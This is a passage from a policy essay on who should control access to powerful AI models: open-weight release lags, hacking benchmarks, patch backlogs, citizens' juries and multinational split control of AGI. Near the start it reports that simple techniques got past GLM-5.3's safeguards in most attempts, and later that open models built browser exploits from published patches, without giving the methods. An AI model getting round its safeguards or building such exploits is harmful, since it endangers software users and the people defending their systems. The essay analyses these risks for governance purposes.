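The third depends on the second, because safeguards rarely work once a model is published. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which does not compete with Z.ai, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open models.

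Falling training costs also matter less than Toner's argument suggests if attackers don't train models themselves. A terrorist group that could never have built GLM-5.3 can download it. So far, buffers have ended when one of a fairly small number of companies decided to publish a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on malicious groups, but its supporters could focus on those companies instead, which would be far less invasive than monitoring every laptop. Falling costs would still limit this approach later, once small groups could afford to train such models themselves.

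It is difficult to get every company to stop publishing its models, because the companies answer to different governments and gain customers by publishing. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that regards Chinese AI as a serious threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight systems. Amazon published a large model, Ergo, on December 1. If even one leading company keeps publishing, restraint by all the others achieves very little.

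Another reply to Toner is that defenders will always have a better model than attackers, because they can use the newest closed model while attackers have only an older open one. Toner thinks this will help in some cases, but she treats it as one part of adaptation. A better model doesn't help a water company that hasn't installed what the model recommends. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He concluded that companies "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

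Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want something close to her own position, such as delaying open release by a year or two and improving protection against Chinese theft. She and *Superintelligence Strategy* disagree mainly about what to do when such a delay ends. If there is still no good defence against an engineered virus by then, her approach would mean accepting a serious risk of attack, while permanent restriction would require surveillance that she considers oppressive and unlikely to work.

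### How long the lead lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the buffer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the day a model's weights became public with the first day that a publicly available closed model had the same score on a general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, make a similar comparison using Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

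AISI measures models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and with simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index of hacking ability instead. AISI later used three new ranges with stronger security in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

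| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 175 days at release |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | Various | 4–6 months on public questions, 8–10 on secret ones |
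| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The shortest figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka compares them only with closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open models also do worse when the questions are secret, perhaps because their developers have trained on material that resembles the public questions. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, which is why Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 within a month.

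In hacking, the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It shortened in 2026 and has roughly held since. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's hacking skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, but found the model significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

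None of these measurements covers biology, so the general lag is only a rough guide to the lag there. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it used for comparison, but that result measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. The defences that Toner lists for biology, such as new vaccines, would also take much longer to develop than a software patch.

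Some officials seem to have concluded that restricting access no longer works, at least for hacking. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI hacking capabilities from malicious people.

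### Copying, leaks and independent training

Selling access to a closed model can shorten its lead, because competitors can distil it by training their own models on its answers. The developer can slow this with usage limits and account closures, or prevent it almost entirely by not releasing the model to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Judging by GLM-5.3, stricter controls on distillation would not keep a capability scarce for long. Axios reports that Z.ai improved the model's hacking skills by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A model that practises gets its feedback from whether the attack works, so it doesn't need a better model to copy. Outsiders can't tell how much of GLM-5.3's other ability came from a competitor's answers. Stricter controls might well add weeks or months before rivals catch up, but anyone with enough computing power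 could still use Z.ai's method.

Howard expected theft to defeat restrictions on access, since model weights are numbers that a thief can easily copy. The leak of Meta's LLaMA supports him in part, but Meta had given copies to many outsiders, so the leak is weaker evidence about how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own computers.

Theft did not produce the lags in the table either, because developers published all those open models on purpose. Theft matters more for models that companies withhold. A thief could end the buffer for such a model overnight, perhaps without defenders finding out, whereas Z.ai at least announced what was coming.

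### A five-month lead and a four-year queue

A buffer helps only if defenders can finish their repairs before it ends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the model that gave attackers similar capabilities. Z.ai delayed publishing its weights by two weeks, until about August 28, which gave defenders about 143 days from the Mythos announcement.

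This is plenty of time to patch a single flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer could have patched ten of them, one after another, in the time available. But the average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet. By November 2, 209 days after the announcement, open-source projects had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

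That is about three fixes a day. At that pace, the projects would have fixed about 430 flaws, or 8% of those on the November list, by the time GLM-5.3 came out, and would need another four years to fix the rest. To clear the list in 143 days, they would have had to fix 36 a day. Even with the nearly 200 days that Lee and Barry's estimate of the lag would give them, they would have fixed only about 12%.

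The real pace was not steady, and some of the reports arrived too late for anyone to have fixed them by November. Others may be false alarms, since outside reviewers had not checked them all, and attackers won't find every flaw that Mythos found. Even so, the shortfall is too large for a few more months of restriction to remove, though more maintainers might remove it. Each extra month of delay is also more useful when projects are fixing 36 flaws a day than when they are fixing three.

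After developers fix a flaw, users still have to install the new version. In *a year to fix security*, a software developer who writes as jyn argues that AI has made finding and fixing flaws much faster, and that deploying the fixes is now the hard part. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't updated is exposed until they do.

Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Mozilla's browser, Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the update reaches users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 used fixes at that stage to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. In one attack, the victim only had to visit a web page to let the attacker copy files from their computer. Closed models can do this too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it built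 working attacks from eight of them.

Criminals already exploit software flaws quickly. Digital Today, citing Google's security researchers, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in less than ten hours. Restricting the next frontier model will not help much against such attacks, because an open model can already build them. Software makers could help more by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

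### The months after GLM-5.3

People who feared open weights had predicted serious harm once a model like Mythos became freely available. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that they were probably wrong. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect, and Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April.

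A series of critical flaws in widely used software then became public, including one in the code-hosting platform GitLab, and some people began talking about "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects that companies will be forced to make costly changes to how they maintain their software, but not that public infrastructure will collapse.

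The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders as well as attackers disclose flaws, and a wave of disclosures may mean that repair has sped up. A fairly quiet September also doesn't show that an open release of Mythos in April would have been harmless. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing's participants had spent months finding serious flaws. Attackers with an open Mythos in April would have faced software with most of those flaws still undiscovered. If the harm from GLM-5.3 stays limited, supporters of temporary restriction can claim some of the credit.

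### What open weights leave unequal

Being able to download a model for free doesn't give everyone the same ability to use it. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes if each is stored in one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 35 chips just to load the model. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies a price of about $25,000 a chip, or about $875,000 for all 35.

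Most people will rent such a model instead, often cheaply. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model. But renters still depend on the hosting company. People who want the independence Howard has in mind must pay for the hardware or settle for a smaller model, which Epoch AI estimates is about a year behind the frontier.

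Skill is harder to buy than computing time. A security team can search its own code with GLM-5.3 and judge which of the results are real. A small hospital with no such team gets very little from the model, and would get little from a place in Anthropic's programme, but a criminal gang that already knows how to break into networks can use the model at once. Lack of skill holds back some attackers too. Lambert notes that after finding a flaw in Firefox, someone still has to build a website that exploits it and get people to visit.

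Open weights also leave the decision to publish with the developer. A user can keep a downloaded copy forever, but it falls further behind the frontier every month. Only the few companies that can afford to train its successor decide whether to share it. An organisation that won't run Chinese models already has to wait about six months, instead of three, for a given level of ability. The companies that now publish their best models might be tempted to stop after seeing Meta's experience with leaks and misuse. Everyone else would then be left with what they had already downloaded.

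## The case for citizens' assemblies and juries

Company executives decide whether to publish a model's weights, and executives and officials decide who gets the models that developers hold back. Supporters of citizens' panels would give some of these decisions to ordinary people chosen by lot.

Supporters argue in part that decisions about access depend on how much risk people are willing to take, which no expert can settle for them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" to gain the technology's benefits. Altman knows far more than most people about what OpenAI's models can do, but he has no special authority on how many cyberattacks the public should accept.

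Polls give some idea of what the public thinks. Austin cites one in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But people answer pollsters without preparation, and neither question was about who should have access to a model that can break into computer networks. A panel includes far fewer people, but they have time to learn about the problem first.

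### From lottery to decision

Organisers usually begin by inviting a large random sample of the public. They then hold a second draw among those who accept, balanced so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, region and education. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 700 of them have degrees, compared with 35% of the public. The panel needs 35 graduates and 65 others, so each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate about 22%.

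With many such quotas, only some combinations of volunteers meet them all. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes how a selection algorithm gives each acceptable panel a probability and then draws one. Quotas can't correct every bias, since people who volunteer to spend their weekends on AI policy probably care more about it than those who don't. Paying members and providing childcare help bring in others.

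The members then receive briefing papers and question experts and interested groups. They discuss the issue in moderated small groups, and finally vote or look for wording that most of them can support. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) puts the usual size at 40 to 800 people, who often spend 40 hours or more on the task. Unlike politicians, members have no donors to please and no election to win, as *Why focus on deliberative processes?* points out.

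Most panels so far have been advisory assemblies, which answer one broad question and then dissolve. The campaign group DemocracyNext cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021. A standing council has fixed terms, so it can follow a subject for years. In the Ostbelgien model, named after the German-speaking part of Belgium, a small body chosen by lot picks the questions and larger temporary panels answer them.

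*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* argues that people who serve long terms on a standing body stop resembling the public, and may take bribes or change the rules on their own pay and selection. It proposes juries of 500 to 1,000 people who meet briefly to choose between options that elected legislators have drafted, then disband.

A smaller jury could instead decide a single case. For a model that can hack computer systems, an assembly might say which kinds of organisation should have access, a council might revise those rules as models improve, and a jury might decide whether a particular security firm qualifies.

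### Ovadya's democratic infrastructure

Ovadya fears both a world where a few companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI and one where everyone has it without restriction. To avoid both, he wants governments and companies to pay for what he calls democratic infrastructure, meaning the organisations, methods and software needed to run panels quickly and in many languages. Specialist organisations would run the panels, much as outside firms supply voting machines, so a company could commission a panel without controlling it.

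Ovadya suggests that an AI company, or several together, hold a panel every quarter to update the principles their models follow. The organisers could save months by recruiting members on a fixed schedule and settling the exact question just before the panel met. Such a panel would govern model behaviour, but Ovadya comes closer to access when discussing global agreements, where one question is whether to prohibit the publication of some models.

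*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power an organisation has handed over. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people. The right-hand column below applies the same levels to a developer's restricted model.

| Level | What the panel does | Applied to access |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer writes the criteria and picks the users |
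| L1 | Advises when asked | A panel suggests who should qualify, and the developer makes of this what it likes |
| L2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the developer vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel's criteria apply unless, say, the board publishes a safety reason for changing them |
| L3 | Writes rules that the developer cannot veto | The panel's criteria apply if they are legal and technically feasible |
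| L4 | Meets automatically under set conditions, with binding results | A new panel meets whenever a model passes a set level of hacking skill |
| L5 | Also decides when and how panels meet | Citizens' bodies run the whole system, with checks on one another |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. It might put the release of new models at L2 and the rules for their behaviour at L4. It can also make a decision binding for only two years, or until a model passes a certain test. Such limits would suit access rules, because a capability that is rare today may soon be free to download.

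A higher level is not always better, because a company that binds itself to the decision of a badly informed panel is stuck with a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore propose a "system card" for assessing a panel's quality. It covers, among other things, how representative and well informed the members are, whether outsiders could manipulate them, and whether the company is legally and technically able to carry out their decisions.

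The framework leaves open which decisions citizens should make, but Ovadya and colleagues think the case is strongest when a decision affects third parties, who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of a panel. They mention the safety thresholds a model must meet before release as a likely candidate. Decisions about who gets access to a hacking model fit too, because if a developer approves the wrong applicant, a hospital that has never used the model may lose its records.

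### The People's AI Constitution Council

The most detailed proposal of 2026 concerns model behaviour. Developers now write "constitutions" that set out the values and priorities their models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a People's AI Constitution Council choose which constitutions are good enough for models the US government buys.

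The Council would have 100 members, chosen by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions but not write any. Constitutions could be submitted by AI companies, universities, non-profit research organisations, and members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would check each submission for missing parts and undue risks. The chosen constitutions would last two years, though CAISI could recall the Council earlier if models changed enough to make a constitution inadequate.

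No company would have to adopt any of the three, but one that refused could not win federal contracts that required them. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, expects few companies to give up those contracts and thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

The Council would not decide who may use a model, though it might have changed the argument between Anthropic and the Defense Department. If citizens had chosen a constitution that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, the Department could not have dismissed that limit as one company's private veto. But the government would first have to agree to buy only models that might refuse its orders, and this administration fought hard to avoid buying such a model.

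Frazier proposes that experts from government and industry prepare the Council's briefing and that CAISI vet much of the material. The organisations with the most at stake would then have a large influence on what members learn.

### Other sortition bodies for advanced AI

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne sketches a system of parallel juries to oversee artificial general intelligence. One jury would review safety, and others would handle the economic transition, rights and global questions. Another would settle conflicts between them, and a public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. The safety jury could in principle rule on access, but Vergne does not specify its powers.

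In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a global constitution for AI, written in three stages. Existing chatbots would first ask their hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify or replace the draft. The constitution would cover uses and model behaviour, and perhaps who should govern AI, but would not approve individual users. Landemore earlier co-wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

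In September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) turned to the speed of development. It argues that companies and governments might all prefer a slower race but don't trust one another to slow down. Inspectors could check whether each was keeping its promise, and a global assembly independent of companies and governments would act as a witness that all sides could believe. The assembly would help determine when more powerful models are developed, a question that comes before who may use them.

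Two proposals would give the public authority over rules for AI, but neither covers who gets access to it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) proposes that the public directly help draft the constitutions that govern how companies train models. One Project's *How to Make AI* would have citizens' assemblies decide what AI can and can't do, which is a control on use.

### What an access jury would need

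Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for juries to decide who may use an AI system. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes a similar body, a "collective consent assembly" that would give or refuse permission on everyone's behalf, but for the use of people's data. Expert committees decide who may use some genetic data, but their members are not chosen by lot. A jury on AI access would have to borrow from both these committees and the courts.

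Suppose a developer has refused its most capable hacking model to a four-person firm that tests hospital networks. The jurors would need a narrow question, such as whether the firm may use the model for twelve months on the systems of clients who have agreed in writing, while the developer monitors its requests. They would also need criteria set beforehand, perhaps by an assembly. Otherwise one jury might approve the firm and the next refuse an almost identical competitor.

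The firm would present evidence of its past work, proof that its computers are secure, and reasons why the public model is not enough. Somebody would also have to argue for refusal, because the developer might want the sale and the people an attacker could harm would not know about the hearing. A paid advocate for refusal could investigate the firm's owners and press the firm on what would happen if an employee stole the password.

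Some of the evidence would be secret. The firm's records may reveal weaknesses in its clients' networks, the developer won't want to explain how it detects impostors, and an intelligence agency may know something about the firm's owners. A closed hearing could protect the firm's and the developer's secrets. Jurors could be given a summary of the intelligence, since US criminal courts can already let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary. Requiring jurors to have security clearances would be worse, because the government would then control who was eligible for the lottery.

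Trial juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. If access juries did the same, they would repeat a fault of the developers' programmes. They could instead answer a few written questions about whether the firm is what it claims to be, can protect the model, and needs it for its work. A firm rejected for poor security could then improve it and reapply. An appeal judge could check whether the hearing was fair, and a new jury could consider new evidence.

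Approval should also be reversible. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic control of AI includes the public's ability to withdraw consent once a system is in use. Here the developer would need the power to suspend a user as soon as it saw signs of misuse, and a jury could review the suspension afterwards.

Juries could not hear every application. OpenAI had thousands of individual users in its programme by April 2026. If fifteen jurors spent two days on each of a thousand applications, the hearings would take 30,000 days of jurors' time. Juries would make more sense for appeals and for the most dangerous models, where a few decisions matter a great deal.

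### Fifteen jurors and two voting rules

Even people who are often wrong can make fairly good decisions together if their mistakes are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose that an access jury has 15 members and that each judges an applicant correctly 60% of the time. The chance that at least *k* of them vote to admit is

P(at least *k* votes) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to 15, of C(15, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *j*)

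where *p* is the chance that one juror votes to admit, and C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* jurors out of 15. For a good applicant *p* is 0.6. For a bad one it is 0.4, since a juror who gets the case wrong votes to admit.

| Votes needed to admit | Bad applicants admitted | Good applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 (majority) | 21% | 79% |
| 10 of 15 | 3% | 40% |

With a majority rule, the jury does about as well as a single reviewer who is right 79% of the time. If 90 good applicants and 10 bad ones apply, a majority rule admits about 71 of the good and two of the bad. The ten-vote rule admits only about 36 of the good but, on average, 0.3 of the bad. The stricter rule is worth having only if the harm from admitting one bad applicant is more than about 19 times the benefit of admitting one good applicant. That could easily be true of a model that helps make pathogens,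 but is less likely for one that reviews code.

A larger jury would do better on both counts. With 101 independent jurors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

However, jurors who hear the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the cases are easy, and each juror is right 75% of the time in them. In the other half, misleading evidence, such as forged references or a one-sided briefing, cuts this to 45%. The average is still 60%, but a majority of 15 now admits 34% of bad applicants instead of 21%, and the ten-vote rule admits 13% instead of 3%. Adding jurors makes this worse, because a larger jury is more likely to decide wrongly when the evidence is misleading. A majority of 101 would admit about 42% of bad applicants.

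Discussion can improve or worsen a jury's judgment. A juror who has worked in a hospital may notice something the others missed, but a confident juror who is wrong may persuade several of them. Jurors could vote privately before and after the discussion so that the organisers can see how much it changed their votes. The opposing advocate matters even more, because an advocate who exposes a forged reference helps every juror at once.

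The 60% is an invented figure. Nobody has measured how well ordinary people can tell an honest security firm from a front for criminals.

### What company experiments and public panels have done

AI companies have asked the public for advice several times. The table uses figures from Landemore and from Ovadya and colleagues.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
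| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, in small online groups | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | Advice to Meta |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity, keeping of data | Advice on policies and products |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model to follow | Anthropic trained a research model on them, and later used one clause in training a public model |
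| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of gathering public input | Prototypes |

The clearest result came from Anthropic's experiment, in which the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own. But the company wrote Claude's new constitution, published in January 2026, with a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself. Abiri objects that Anthropic's evident seriousness gives it no democratic authority. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme, says it fell far short of what a company of that reach could support.

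Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's AI forums at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale and say that Anthropic's experiment arguably reached L1 too. Meta's Oversight Board counts as L4 for its rulings on individual posts because Meta must follow them. But its members are mostly lawyers, former policymakers and people from campaign groups. Frazier adds that the board could not keep up with the number of appeals. Juries that rule on individual users could face the same problem.

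Participants in these exercises were never asked who should be allowed to use a model or whether a company should release one, so there is no direct evidence on whether a panel would restrict access more or less than a company or government would.

Public bodies have sometimes gone further than companies. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes an online assembly on scam adverts that used deepfakes, which met at 44 virtual tables of ten. Software summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table could put forward only ideas that all ten members could live with, which filtered out the most drastic ones. In July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that put new duties on advertising platforms. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that Canadian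 assemblies on online expression recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about automated decisions. Both countries' assemblies dealt with how companies behave and what people do online rather than with access to AI systems.

France gave its Citizens' Convention for Climate a much bigger task. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and made 149 proposals. Vergne says policy now includes more than 60% of them, although any such figure depends on whether proposals the government weakened are counted.

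Researchers know more about Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010. About two dozen voters chosen by lot spend several days studying one ballot measure, question campaigners and experts, and write a short statement that the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 one panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure that raised minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. In an online experiment, the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues found that reading the panel's statement improved Oregon voters' knowledge of the measure and changed how they intended to vote, compared with voters who had not seen it. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote.

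The review costs only $100,000 to $150,000 per election cycle, but it stopped for lack of money, though it is still in Oregon law. The experiment is good evidence that a panel can help other people understand a difficult question. It is weaker evidence for an access jury. A jury's decision to approve a user can be checked against whether that user later misuses the model, but a ballot measure has no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether panels reach correct verdicts.

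### Expertise

Critics doubt that people without training can judge a frontier model. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* answers by separating four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing whether an institution acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, and they are too slow to choose the response to an emergency, though they can set limits on that response in advance.

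Decisions about access raise questions of both value and fact. Whether hospitals should get a hacking model before banks is a question of value, and a citizens' panel that has heard from both can answer it at least as legitimately as Anthropic can. Investigators will usually be better at establishing facts, such as whether a particular applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. A panel is therefore more useful for writing the criteria than for checking identities. It could also audit a sample of past decisions, including refusals, to see whether a developer had favoured its biggest customers.

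### Speed and secrecy

An assembly that started recruiting when a dangerous model appeared might report just as the capability became free to download. Frazier's Council would spend three months on its briefing alone. By comparison, Lutnick restricted Fable 5 within three days of its release, and defenders had less than five months between Mythos and GLM-5.3.

Members can do much of the work before a model arrives, since they can decide which defenders should get access first without knowing which model it will be. Officials or developers could then restrict a model at once under rules that citizens had approved, and answer to a jury later. Holding panels on a fixed timetable, as Ovadya suggests, would also save time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools for summarising discussion allow assemblies and consultations to include tens of thousands of people, but these tools do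 little to reduce the time each member needs to understand the question.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An assembly can discuss in public how much hacking ability is too much, but it may be dangerous to show a large group exactly what a model can do. If members see only a summary, the officials who provide it control the most important evidence. An independent expert with access to the full material could tell members whether the summary was fair, though they would have to trust the expert.

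### Manipulation

Developers, governments and applicants would have reasons to influence a panel. According to *From Clicks to Consensus*, research has found that panels are not easily swayed by the way elites present an issue. But most of those panels only gave advice, and companies will try harder to influence a panel when its verdict is worth a large contract.

Random selection makes it difficult to bribe jurors in advance, but a small jury is easier to bribe once it has met. A bad applicant in the 15-person example gets six votes on average, so bribing four of the other nine jurors would usually be enough under the ten-vote rule. Secret ballots make such a deal harder to enforce, because the briber can't check how anyone voted. A jury of several hundred would cost much more to corrupt, but also to run.

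The organisers have an easier way to influence the outcome, since they choose the question, the experts and the moderators. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* suggests letting juries choose the people who appoint and supervise moderators. AI moderators would need supervision too. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 frontier models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. If such a model summarises a discussion about AI, it may shift the result toward those values without anyone intending it.

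### Enforcement

A citizens' panel cannot enforce its own verdict. It depends on whoever controls access to the AI system to comply, and most AI companies have not promised to do so. A developer could sign a contract with an outside trustee that obliges it to follow a jury's decision, or a legislature could require it to. Even then, a government could overrule an approval, as the June directive overruled Anthropic's choice of partners.

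Some scholars doubt that temporary panels should be the main hope. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the amount of research on random selection and deliberation, and favours studying the lasting groups through which citizens influence politics instead. A union or a patients' organisation can keep up pressure on a company for years after a jury has disbanded. Panels need such groups to notice when a company ignores a verdict. But these groups have their own members and causes, so they can't replace a neutral jury in a dispute between two applicants.

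### National juries and everyone else

A jury of Americans could deny a hospital in Kenya access to a model, or approve a user whose mistake damages networks in Brazil, and nobody in either country would have a vote. Foreign customers were in a similar position in June 2026, when a US official cut off their access. Choosing the decision-makers by lot would not give foreigners a say if only Americans were eligible.

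Several groups want panels with members from different countries. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to include community assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, though its first subject would be climate. Meta's forum shows that a company can bring together people from 32 countries, and Ovadya notes that Chinese citizens took part in a pilot of a global climate assembly.

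A global assembly would be more representative but have even less power to enforce its decisions. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners still invoke even though no court can enforce it and many signatories violate it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Citizens could decide the rules, but the governments and companies that control the research and chips would still have to agree to impose those penalties.

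## The case for requiring several parties to agree

Anthropic and US officials already jointly review some applicants for the company's most permissive cybersecurity tier. Split control would extend joint review to any use or release of the most powerful systems, and would require consent from some parties that the strongest party cannot give orders to.

A single company or official made each of the main access decisions of 2026, including the choice of Glasswing's partners, Lutnick's June letter and the publication of GLM-5.3. Any of them could have been wrong, and even a careful decision-maker can be replaced by someone less careful.

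Most proposals for split control concern future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that whoever builds AGI first might gain a large enough lead to become a world government in practice. If several democracies shared control and one turned authoritarian, the others could still resist.

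### A company, a consortium and a network of laboratories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would change the present system least. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would keep development inside ordinary companies but open their shares to buyers worldwide. In one version, a single American firm, AGI Corp, sells several classes of share, some with many more votes than others, and no country may own more than, say, 20%. The company chooses its products and customers, but the US government can block a product it considers unsafe, so a release needs both to agree.

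Foreign governments have weaker powers. They can vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom also suggests giving these governments a remote off switch. Each country would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries staying silent to stop the machines.

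A consortium of governments would also give allies a say before a release. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders: the Five Eyes countries and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The consortium would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

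A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions, as could any four other founders.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the rule about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could remove the allies' veto. If the 23% of shares that are still unsold don't count, the United States' 52% becomes 67.5% of the vote, and it could publish a model's weights without any ally's agreement. It could do the same if companies, which have no votes, bought the whole 23%.

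Forethought based this design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%.

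Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its members signed. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its own vote. The United States had the technology to go ahead alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. The United States depends on allies even more for AI, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of some machines that chip factories need. But Intelsat is weaker evidence that a state would share control of a technology with great military value, since armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications.

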